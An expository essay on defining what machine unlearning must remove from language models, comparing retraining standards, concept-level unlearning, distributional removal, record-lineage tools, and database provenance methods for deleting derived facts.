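# Defining what a language model must forget when the target is knowledge rather than training records

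## Deleting records and removing knowledge

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something from a model after training. The term first meant undoing the effect of particular training records, such as one person's data. Researchers now also use it for removing knowledge from language models, including knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Knowledge lacks the clear boundaries of a record, which either is in the training data or is not. Someone therefore has to decide what the model must forget before anyone can judge whether a method has removed it.

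### How a language model holds what it learned

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network processes text and predicts each next word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word a little more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It leaves developers with a set of weights that does not contain the documents themselves, although a model can reproduce some of them nearly word for word.

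A database stores the sentence "Susan lives in Philadelphia" in a row of a table, and a clerk can delete that row without touching any other. Training a language model on the same sentence slightly changes a great many weights, and a vast number of other sentences change those same weights before and after it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) builds its whole argument on this contrast, and argues that nobody has a clean way to find one training example in a model's parameters and erase it.

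Knowledge is harder to remove when many documents repeat it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of "Biden is the US president", which appeared in news articles, books, text messages and blog posts. Even a method that perfectly removed the influence of a single document would require finding every document that states the fact.

Knowledge is spread unevenly over the weights, though. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) locates neurons tied to one person or thing, and tests whether the model also accesses its knowledge through them when the name is an alias, misspelled or in another language. But locating these neurons does not show that the knowledge is stored there as a separate entry that can be deleted. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one neuron can serve several unrelated concepts, so switching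 it off is likely to damage more than the target. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that models have several mechanisms that can do the same job, and that the best place to edit a fact is often not where researchers located it.

Developers can remove knowledge more effectively if they plan for it before training. One technique, gradient routing, restricts updates from chosen training data to one region of the network, which the developer can later remove. This requires training from scratch, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out, so it doesn't help with a finished model whose knowledge has already spread through the network.

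### From privacy to hazardous knowledge

The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang used it in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Ordinary computer systems copy a piece of data, compute statistics from it, and then compute more data from those statistics, so deleting the original can leave the derived data behind. Cao and Yang called this network of data, computations and derived data the data's "lineage", and wanted systems that could forget "certain data and their lineages". A member of their laboratory ran into this problem after a friend borrowed his laptop and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member's phone kept sending him news about the show even after he had deleted the search.

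Their first motive was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October 2014. Their other motive was security. An attacker can make a malware detector miss malware by slipping false examples into its training data, and the detector then has to forget those examples.

Their method rewrites the learning algorithm so that the model depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the system subtracts that record's contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method suited many of the learning algorithms then in use, but it does not suit a language model, because each adjustment during training depends on the weights left by all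 earlier adjustments, so there is no short list of sums to subtract from.

The question of what to do about derived data is as old as the term "machine unlearning." Cao and Yang's lineage runs from an identifiable record through the computations that used it, but hazardous knowledge doesn't have to come from any single record.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, then prompted more work on unlearning. It lets people require companies to delete their personal data, and many researchers took it to cover models trained on the data as well. Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still very much up for debate. Research grew quickly after models that generate text and images arrived. The same group counted 810 papers on unlearning up to 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Of the 790 papers since 2016, only 106 mention the GDPR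 or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Searching only abstracts must miss some relevant papers, but privacy was clearly no longer the only reason to work on unlearning.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, list the newer targets: the Harry Potter books, artistic styles, toxic language, hidden backdoors, and knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Liu sorts these purposes into two categories. In "access revocation", people want to withdraw data they own. In "model correction", the developer wants to repair something undesirable in the model. Hazardous knowledge belongs in the second category. Nobody owns it or supplies a list of documents to delete. Researchers usually cannot draw up the list themselves, because they work on large models whose training data they neither chose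 nor know. Triantafillou and colleagues note that, as a result, the examples researchers give a model to unlearn may never have been in its training data.

### Removal and suppression

An unlearning method starts from a trained model and a forget set, which is the collection of training examples or facts that it should remove. The retain set is the collection that should survive. In a privacy case the retain set is simply the rest of the training data. With language models it is more often a chosen sample, and it has a working part in the method. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, give the common recipe as further training that minimises

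L = L_f + λL_r

Here L_f falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the text in the forget set, L_r rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of L_r relative to L_f. Without L_r, the damage tends to spread to the rest of the model's abilities.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called unlearning, removal and suppression. Removal means taking the effect of chosen training data out of the model. The sure way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model. Suppression means stopping the model from stating something without removing it from the model, either by further training that makes the unwanted text less likely or by filtering the model's output.

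Achieving one goal does not by itself achieve the other. Suppressed information may still be in the weights. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most had only suppressed the information. Ren and colleagues therefore classify methods by their designers' intent, and warn that many methods designed to remove information may in practice suppress it.

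Removing records from the training data does not guarantee that a model will be unable to produce similar content. Developers trained the image generator CommonCanvas only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because people had shared holiday photos from Disney World under open licences.

Which goal matters depends on who is asking. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice in effect required suppression when it told Google to keep certain links out of its European search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A person who objects to a company having used their data at all wants removal. For hazardous knowledge, suppression might be enough while a company runs the model on its own computers behind its own filters. It protects much less once the company publishes the weights, because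 anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter.

Removal falls short because it works only on what Bogen and colleagues call "observed information", which is whatever a model was shown in training. It does not reach "latent information", which the model was never shown but which someone can derive or draw out of it because of the patterns it learned. Latent information extends to "higher-order concepts" such as Spiderman, gravity or mathematical reasoning, though Bogen and colleagues admit that the line between these and other latent information is somewhat arbitrary. An engineer can search a training set for a sentence and delete it, but cannot search it for everything someone could work out from the remaining sentences.

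Deleting dangerous records may not remove dangerous knowledge, which is a serious gap for safety. A high-school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, even if no single page is dangerous. Deleting the whole course would prevent that derivation but also leave the model ignorant of chemistry.

### One fact and its neighbours

Bogen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a harmless example. The training data contains two sentences: Susan lives in Philadelphia, and Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday. Suppose someone asks to have the first sentence deleted.

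The model may still produce the paraphrase "Susan's home is in Philadelphia". Hardly anyone would accept a deletion that allowed this, but it can easily happen. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an experiment with two common unlearning methods in which the model stopped producing the target sentences but went on producing others with the same meaning. The methods had lowered the probability of one wording, and some of that probability had moved to the paraphrases.

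The model may also produce "Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday". This is a derived fact, which is new but follows from the two original sentences by the rule that a person who is at a house is in the city where the house stands. It could be false if Carlos joins the party by video call. Researchers who edit facts in models already treat paraphrases and derived facts separately. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they traditionally checked that an edit carried over to paraphrases, and needed separate tests, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, to check whether it also carried over to the facts that follow from it.

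Whether a derived fact should be removed along with its source is much less obvious. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. In Susan's case, nobody asked for Carlos's plans to be kept secret.

But a model can also deduce the target from facts it keeps. Suppose it still knows that Carlos will spend all of Thursday in Philadelphia and that he will be at Susan's house that evening. Together, these imply that Susan's house is in Philadelphia. Neither does so alone, so removing either would block the deduction. Both have innocent uses, and the request gives no basis for choosing which to remove.

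People can also guess facts that they can't derive from what remains. Suppose a model has learned that Susan works in Philadelphia, has a local telephone number and uses a library there. No rule establishes from these facts that she lives in Philadelphia, since she might commute from New Jersey, but that guess would probably be right. It is an inference but not a derived fact, because "inference" covers any conclusion that someone can draw from what remains, including a merely probable one. Each clue changes the probability only a little, so deleting one may have almost no effect.

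Some of the clues that let a model infer a fact may come from the user's prompt. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model makes a good guess about the person's health based on what it learned from similar people's records.

Removing a piece of knowledge from a language model could mean removing the sentence that states it, paraphrases of that sentence, what follows from it, what implies it, or what makes it a good guess. Researchers have given five answers to the question of which of these must be removed.

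- What must go is the influence of the records in the forget set, and nothing more, which is the sense of "unlearning" that Yoon and colleagues want to keep.
- What must go is the whole concept that the forget set illustrates, including the influence of training examples that nobody listed, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues mean by the word.
- What must go is the fact together with enough of the facts that imply it, so that nobody can deduce it from those that the model keeps.
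- What must go is whatever would let an observer infer the target from the remaining data with more confidence than a set limit allows.
- What must go is the ability to answer a fixed set of test questions, such as those of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biological, chemical and cyber security.

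## The retraining standard: without the records or without the whole concept

Under the retraining standard, researchers ask whether the unlearned model could pass for one trained from the start without certain data. They can apply this standard whether the target is a list of records or a whole concept, but the target determines which data the imagined training run leaves out.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

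Let D be the training data and S the forget set, which is part of D. The retain set, D \ S, is everything in D except S. Let A be the learning algorithm, so A(D) is the model it produces from D. An unlearning method U takes the trained model, the forget set and the training data, and produces a new model, U(A(D), S, D). The reference for judging it is A(D \ S), the model retrained from scratch on the retain set.

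Two runs of A on the same data give different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. A method U achieves exact unlearning if, for every training set D and every forget set S, U(A(D), S, D) and A(D \ S) have the same distribution.

Large models rarely allow this, so most researchers accept a near match. The usual version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Triantafillou and colleagues take their form of it from a 2021 paper by Neel and others. A method U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

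Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

R can be any set of models that share a property, such as completing "Susan lives in" with "Philadelphia". ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and retraining would produce a model with this property 20% of the time. Unlearning must then produce one between about 18% and 22.2% of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning again. Yoon and colleagues add that researchers may measure closeness in other ways, in the weights or in behaviour, as long as they compare against the retrained model.

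The definition does not require the model to fail on the forget set. If the retrained model would complete Susan's sentence correctly, because her address appears elsewhere in its training data or because it guesses well, the unlearned model should do so too. A model that refuses every question about Susan may differ more from the retrained model than one that answers.

The standard also protects privacy less well than its history suggests. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a service that publishes the sum of everyone's numbers and publishes it again after Alice deletes hers. The second sum is exactly what retraining would give, and subtracting it from the first reveals Alice's number. Deletion can also expose other people. If the service publishes the median of an odd number of values, and Alice deletes a value above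 it, the new median is the next value down, which belongs to someone who did not request a deletion. Cohen and colleagues also construct a task in which an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one by one.

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) attributes the problem to defining unlearning as perfect retraining. That definition constrains what the outputs are, but a privacy definition has to limit what they reveal.

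### The case for a fixed forget set

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard with a precisely specified forget set. Their best argument is that this fixes both the target, which is a list of training records, and the baseline, which is the result of retraining without them. Two people who disagree about what is dangerous could then still agree on whether a method meets the standard.

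An instruction to "forget harmful behaviour" doesn't specify which records to remove or how much of the concept. For bomb-making, the developer has to choose between blocking only step-by-step instructions and also blocking broadly relevant chemistry. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Even a single fact can be ambiguous. If the model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, the training data doesn't determine whether a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital must also go. Yoon and colleagues regard this as a policy choice, and they don't think formal methods remove it. A developer who stores knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and deletes everything that follows from the target, still has to choose which links count and how far to follow them.

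Their definition also covers effects that a simple question-and-answer test would miss. They imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to unlearn it. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep the improved skill at mathematics. Under the retraining standard, the model must also lose whatever part of that skill a model trained without the data would lack. A developer may have good reasons to keep the skill, but that is a different goal from unlearning as they define it.

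Yoon and colleagues sort the other work that goes by the name of unlearning into five overlapping groups, according to what its designers intend:

- Likelihood suppression lowers the probability of chosen outputs through further training.
- Representation obfuscation distorts the model's internal activity on chosen topics, so that its answers there become unreliable.
- Knowledge editing overwrites one association with another.
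- Behavioural refusal trains the model to say that it doesn't know.
- Inference-time intervention adds filters or changes the prompt, and leaves the weights alone.

They consider all of these methods useful, but object that the shared name hides what each one guarantees. They find the same confusion in the benchmarks.

One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just to obtain a reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that the expense doesn't change the goal, and that researchers can name a substitute, such as the last copy of the model saved before it saw the data. Another objection is that a retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set, because the same information appears elsewhere in D \ S. They accept this, and say that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use the remaining data if it is authorised.

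That is a reasonable answer to an author who withdraws a book, but it doesn't ensure that a model loses hazardous knowledge. A developer could remove the influence of fifty pages about a pathogen and meet the retraining standard even if the model can still explain the same material from a fifty-first page. If the forget set S contains only text that was never in the training data D, then D \ S equals D, and the correct result under this standard is to leave the model unchanged.

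The baseline is also somewhat less fixed than Yoon and colleagues suggest. Models learn from small batches of examples, and a developer who removes records can leave gaps in the batches or close them. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) reports training a small language model on the same retained records in three such ways and getting three different sets of weights. A definition that compares whole distributions can accommodate this variation, but only once someone has fully specified the learning algorithm.

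Data preparation raises a similar question because developers often drop near-duplicates before training. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) studies a rule under which each record blocks later ones that resemble it, so deleting a record can let in another that it had been blocking. In a sample of 1,001 records from AskUbuntu, a question-and-answer site, deleting one excluded record admitted another at 13 of the 51 similarity cutoffs tested. Retraining from the raw collection can thus bring in a near copy of the text that someone wanted removed. Still, a developer can write rules for batches and duplicates once and apply them to every request, which is much easier than agreeing on what counts as harmful chemistry.

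### Leaving out every example of the concept

Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as Yoon and colleagues but use "unlearning" for the other kind of removal. They call removing S's influence "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the concept that S illustrates. They argue that training fits a model to a finite set of examples, but that the model has learned something, in the ordinary sense of the word, only if it also does well on examples outside that set. Untraining reverses the fit, so unlearning should extend beyond the examples that the developer supplies.

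Let B be a concept or behaviour, and let S-full be the set of all examples of B in the training data. The forget set S contains some representative members of S-full. A method unlearns B if its output, U(A(D), S, D), is indistinguishable from A(D \ S-full), the model trained without any of S-full. The method receives only S, so it must generalize from those examples to the rest of S-full. If S contains every example of B, untraining and unlearning are the same.

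How far they differ in other cases depends on how much the model relied on the records in S. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020. For training example i, with input x_i and correct label y_i, it is

mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, for f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, for f trained on D without i]

A photo of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would hardly ever call that cat a chair unless it had trained on the mislabelled photo. An ordinary cat photo scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it from other cat photos. Cross-influence uses the same subtraction but tests a different example from the one removed, so it measures how much training on example i helps the model with example j.

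When the records in S have low memorisation and cross-influence scores, untraining them should leave the model as it is, because a model retrained without S would behave the same. When memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, untraining lowers performance only on S. When both are high, it lowers performance on other examples too. Scores for single records can be misleading for a large set, though. If ten pages state the same fact, removing any one changes little, but removing all ten may remove the fact from the model.

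Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. The forget set consists of two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies the other shapes correctly. Similarly, untraining works on a trick that appears in a single document, but not on a standard laboratory technique that hundreds of documents describe.

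Experiments with corrupted training data suggest that this distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and others, who tested unlearning methods with all of the corrupted examples in the forget set and then with only some of them. Methods built for untraining failed badly when some corrupted examples were missing from the set. Removing a whole concept also requires a different test. A membership inference attack, which tries to guess whether a given record was in the training data, is a sensible check on untraining. But a model that keeps the whole concept can pass, because the attack tests only the listed records.

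Unlearning in this sense is much closer to what people want for hazardous knowledge. But it relies on S-full, which Triantafillou and colleagues, who call their definition a sketch, admit may be impossible to specify in practice. One reason is the size of the training data. Another is that when S is smaller than S-full, it does not determine which concept it represents. For example, three papers on growing anthrax bacteria could represent anthrax, bacterial culture, or microbiology. Each reading gives a different S-full and a different reference model, and choosing between them is the sort of policy decision that Yoon and colleagues wanted to keep out of the definition.

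Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general capabilities, such as an image model's ability to detect edges. Such a capability may come from many different examples, and no natural subset of the data accounts for it. Some abilities that worry safety researchers seem similar. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, probably comes from a great deal of ordinary code and discussion of bugs, so it is hard to say what S-full would be.

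Even if the list is complete, the reference model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its data. Developers face the same risk when they filter dangerous documents out before pre-training.

### Treating the concept as a distribution

Another way to define the target is to describe the unwanted material statistically. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2026), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, treat it as a probability distribution p₁, and the material worth keeping as another, p₂. The developer deletes some of the data so that the remainder has a distribution p that is far from p₁ and close to p₂:

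KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ β

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how poorly p fits samples from the other distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A larger α means more thorough removal, and a smaller β means less damage.

For bell curves of equal spread, Allouah and colleagues derive the best possible trade-off. For any α of at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), the smallest achievable β is

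β = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))²

If KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) is 2, the developer can reach α = 2 with β = 0 by making the remaining data match p₂. Reaching α = 8 requires β = 2, because the remaining data must then be further from the unwanted material than the wanted material is.

The developer may not have to delete all the unwanted material. Allouah and colleagues rank the unwanted samples, roughly by how different they are from the material worth keeping, and delete the most distinctive first. In the final version of their paper, they report strong effects across text and image datasets, such as halving the accuracy on the unwanted material, with 15–82% less deletion than full removal.

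The results on toxic comments are less encouraging for anyone who has found only part of the dangerous material. Allouah and colleagues treated all comments containing any of five common swear words as unwanted, and retrained a classifier after deleting growing shares of them. Its recall, the share of these comments that it still handled correctly, stayed at about 0.88 until roughly 80% of them were deleted, because the classifier could still learn from the rest. These results are also averages over a population. A model that gives out a working recipe half the time is still dangerous, even though one that is wrong about cats that often has largely forgotten them.

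The framework also takes the boundary of the concept as given. The experiment on comments used five swear words to define it. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the KL conditions with a more general one, based on how reliably a statistical test could distinguish the edited data from the unwanted data. They assume that "some upstream process" has already supplied samples of each kind. A developer can therefore use distributional unlearning to choose which examples to delete first, but only after someone has defined the concept and identified examples of it.

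### What record tracking can do

Even plain untraining requires someone to find the records. Training pipelines split, merge and repackage text, usually without preserving who wrote it. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that gives each training record a digital fingerprint and links it to its source passages and their authors. When an author withdraws, the tool uses these links to return a list of records.

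Xue tested it on Chinese Wikipedia. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99, so deleting the whole sample would have removed 101 times as many records as necessary. For a bot that had worked on 7,953 records, the factor was only 1.3. Because deleting everything is the crudest alternative, these factors mostly reflect each contributor's share of the records.

A better test is whether exact lists improve unlearning. Xue fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers from the same pages, then unlearned three contributors one at a time. The table gives results for Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from the forget set. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Extraction is the share of forget-set answers the model could reconstruct from partial prompts. The last column scores a membership inference attack,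 where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Forget perplexity | Retain perplexity | Extraction | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| The contributor's own records | 7.3–8.3 | 6.3–7.0 | 0.50–0.88 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Random records, same number | 8.1–8.3 | 7.4–7.5 | 0.05–0.45 | 0.47–0.58 |

Exact lists reduced the damage to the retained text by 7–16% compared with random ones. These were single runs, and exact lists had no such advantage on a second measure, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained questions. With a different method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the model forgot almost nothing whichever list it received.

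Extraction stayed high with the exact lists. Xue suggests that the model had absorbed knowledge "beyond record boundaries", though the unlearning may also have been too weak. Xue reads the high membership inference scores as a sign that the lists identified text the model had memorised. But the score before unlearning was at chance level, so unlearning may have left a detectable mark. Under the retraining standard, such a mark would count against the result, since a model that had never seen the records should also score about 0.5.

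Abdullah X shows that a developer can remove records exactly if the training system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves copies of the model during training. To delete a record, the system returns to a copy from before the record first appeared and repeats the rest of the run, replacing the record each time it appears with a dummy example that has no effect on the weights. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the records this way. All 2,775,208,960 stored numbers matched those from a separate run without the deleted records.

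The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. The system has to repeat the training from the first deleted record onward, and if the deleted records are scattered at random, the first probably appears early. On average, deleting one record means repeating half of the run, and deleting twenty means repeating about 95%. Abdullah X also logged only a further round of training on an existing model, so the method could not remove anything the model had learned before that.

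Exact deletion does not necessarily change what a model can answer. In another run, Abdullah X used exact deletion to remove 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and compared how strongly the model favoured the correct answers to those 400 before and after. On a scale from 0 (identical score distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was only 0.015. Abdullah X draws no causal conclusion, because nobody had measured how well the model did before it trained on the questions.

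### Why a record's lineage is not a fact's provenance

OriginBlame and the replay system both track lineage, so a developer can see who wrote a record and which training steps used it. The provenance of a fact, by contrast, is the set of stored facts it depends on and how they combine to produce it.

In the example of Susan, a developer can find the record "Susan lives in Philadelphia" and remove its influence exactly, but the model may still deduce her city from the two facts about Carlos's Thursday. The provenance of Susan's city would list both alternatives, the sentence by itself or the two facts together. This would show that the developer has to delete the sentence and at least one of the two facts. Lineage cannot show this because the records about Carlos have a different author and no link to the sentence. OriginBlame can list several sources for one record, but the list does not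 distinguish sources that would each have been enough alone from sources that were all necessary.

The same problem arises without any deduction when a fact appears in several documents. The unlearning benchmark *DUSK* (2025) uses documents that share some facts and each contain some unique ones. When a document is withdrawn, a method passes if the model forgets the facts found only in that document and keeps those that also appear in the others. This standard suits an author who asks for a document to be removed. With hazardous knowledge, however, the shared facts may be the ones that most need to be removed, and a method that removed them would fail the test.

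Working out provenance requires knowing the rule that turns inputs into results. Jayraj and colleagues have such a rule for their duplicate filter: a record enters the training set exactly when it has not been deleted and all the earlier records that resemble it are gone. They can therefore write each record's contribution as t · (1 − x) · b, where t is what the record adds to the training statistics, x is 1 if someone has deleted the record and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 only if every record blocking it is gone. From such expressions they compute the effect of any permitted series of deletions without starting again. They borrowed the method from database theory, where the rules are explicit. Language model training has no comparable rule that shows which documents or combinations of documents are enough for the model to know a fact.

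## Database provenance and the deletion of derived facts

Since the early 1980s, database researchers have studied how to remove a derived fact by deleting some of the facts that imply it. Their work gives a precise form to one answer to what a model should forget, which is the target fact and enough of the facts that imply it so that it can no longer be derived.

### Tables, queries and rules

A relational database keeps its facts in tables. Each row is one fact, and each column holds one kind of value, such as a name or a city. Suppose a housing office has five tables, and these are the rows that matter for Susan:

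| Symbol | Table | Fact in the row |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | Homes | Susan lives in Philadelphia |
| a | Buildings | Elm Court is in Philadelphia |
| b | Tenancies | Susan rents a flat in Elm Court |
| c | Permits | Susan has a resident's parking permit for Elm Court |
| d | Voters | Susan is registered to vote in Philadelphia |

A query is a question in a formal language, and the database system answers it by building a new table from the stored ones. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, projection drops columns, join pairs rows from different tables that share a value, and union merges lists of rows. To find the tenants' cities, the system joins Tenancies to Buildings on the building's name and then drops the building column, which leaves people and cities. A view is a query result that people consult as if it were a stored table.

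Datalog, a language for writing rules, expresses the same step as

city(x, y) ← lives_in(x, z), located(z, y)

The part to the left of the arrow holds whenever everything to the right of it does. So x lives in city y if x lives in some building z and z is in y. The office has four more rules, and for simplicity none of them has exceptions:

- A person lives in a city if the Homes table lists them there.
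- A tenant of a building lives in it.
- The holder of a resident's permit for a building lives in it.
- A person registered to vote in a city lives there.

The target is the fact that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The office stores it directly as t0, but it also follows from a and b, from a and c, and from d. A clerk who deletes only t0 leaves three ways to derive it.

### What a result depends on

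A list of the rows that a query result depends on doesn't show whether the result would survive the deletion of one of them. OriginBlame's lists of sources have the same limitation. In an example from Glavic's *Data Provenance* (2021), a query returns the name of everyone who drinks more than one cup of coffee a day, and the name "Peter" depends on two rows, one for a student and one for a teacher. Either row is enough to produce the name, so deleting only one would leave it in the result. The list would be the same if the query required both rows, but then deleting either would remove the name.

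Database researchers call such a list the lineage of a result. (Cao and Yang used the word for the reverse, everything computed from a record.) The target's lineage is {t0, a, b, c, d}, which doesn't show that d alone is enough or that b is useless without a.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) introduced two kinds of provenance in *Why and Where*. The why-provenance of a result is the source data that influenced whether the result exists, and its where-provenance is the places in the source data that its values came from.

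Why-provenance groups the rows into sets, each of which is enough to produce the result. For the target it is

{{t0}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {d}}

These four sets are the target's witnesses. A witness is a minimal set of stored facts that is enough to derive a given fact. The set {a, b, d} is enough but not minimal, because d alone is enough. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) uses "witness" for any sufficient set and adds "minimal" when needed. It reports that two queries that always give the same answers also have the same minimal witnesses, even if the queries are written differently. Suppose the office added a redundant rule that derives Susan's city from a and d together. The rule would add {a, d} to the list, but that set contains {d}, so the minimal witnesses would not change.

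Where-provenance traces each value in an answer to the rows it came from. In the answer about Susan, "Philadelphia" comes from rows t0, a and d, and "Susan" comes from t0, b, c and d. This helps someone trace a misspelling, or carry a comment on one cell along with its value into later tables. It is less helpful for deletion, because a row can be essential to a derivation without supplying any value in the answer. If Susan's tenancy named only a flat number, and another row placed that flat in Elm Court, the row about the flat would supply neither "Susan" nor "Philadelphia", but deleting it would still break the derivation.

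### Adding alternatives and multiplying joint uses

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned these lists into algebraic expressions. Each stored fact gets its own symbol. When a derivation uses several facts, the system multiplies their symbols, and when a fact can be derived in several ways, it adds the expressions for those derivations. The paper uses "why-provenance" for what Cheney and colleagues call lineage.

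"Susan lives in Elm Court" follows from the tenancy or from the parking permit, so its expression is b + c. To get from the building to the city, the system also needs a, so it multiplies by a. Adding the two direct routes gives

t0 + a(b + c) + d = t0 + ab + ac + d

This polynomial is the target's how-provenance. Each product in it is one way of deriving the target.

The symbols follow most of the rules of school arithmetic, but there is no subtraction or division. The order of addition or multiplication doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Mathematicians call this structure a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues chose it because some familiar ways to rearrange a query, such as changing the order of joins, are valid for annotated tables exactly when the annotations follow these laws.

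A polynomial can also record how many times a derivation uses a fact. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who wants a trip that starts in Argentina and ends in Brazil. One such trip crosses from Argentina to Brazil, goes on to Bolivia, returns to Argentina and crosses to Brazil again. The product for this trip contains the square of the symbol for the Argentina–Brazil crossing. Why-provenance drops the exponent, so it doesn't record whether the trip uses the crossing once or twice. The exponent doesn't matter for deletion, because deleting the crossing from the database rules out the trip in either case.

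Deleting a fact means setting its symbol to 0. The target disappears when the whole polynomial becomes 0, so every product must lose at least one factor. That requires deleting t0 and d, since each is a product on its own. To remove ab + ac, the office can delete either a, or both b and c. There are therefore two minimal deletion sets:

- {t0, d, a}
- {t0, d, b, c}

Restoring any one fact from either set would make the target derivable again.

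The set containing a is smaller, but it may be the worse choice. Suppose Elm Court has 200 tenants, and the office can derive the city of the 199 besides Susan only from their tenancies and the building's location. Deleting a would then remove the city of all 199 from the view. Deleting b and c removes one more row from the database but keeps the other tenants' cities in the view. It also removes more information about Susan, since the office can no longer derive that she lives in Elm Court.

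### From whether to how easily

The polynomial is useful for more than deletion because its symbols can stand for many kinds of value. The same polynomial can be used to answer different questions, depending on the values chosen and what "add" and "multiply" mean for them. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the polynomial this way gives the same result as running the query on the chosen values from the start. The office can therefore compute the polynomial once and use it to test as many deletions as it likes.

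To ask whether the target is derivable, let each symbol be true if the office still has the fact and false if it doesn't. Addition becomes "or" and multiplication becomes "and":

t0 or (a and b) or (a and c) or d

To ask how easy the derivation is, let each symbol be the effort of finding that fact, and a deleted fact be infinitely expensive. Someone who needs two facts has to find both, so multiplication becomes ordinary addition. Someone with a choice of derivations takes the cheapest, so addition becomes "take the minimum". Suppose it takes one hour to find a, two to find b, five to find c and ten to find d. Reading t0 takes no effort, because it is the answer. The least effort is

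min(0, 1 + 2, 1 + 5, 10) = 0

Deletions change the result as follows:

| Facts deleted | What remains of the polynomial | Derivable? | Least effort in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | t0 + ab + ac + d | Yes | 0 |
| t0 | ab + ac + d | Yes | 3 |
| t0, b | ac + d | Yes | 6 |
| t0, a | d | Yes | 10 |
| t0, a, d | 0 | No | Infinite |
| t0, b, c, d | 0 | No | Infinite |

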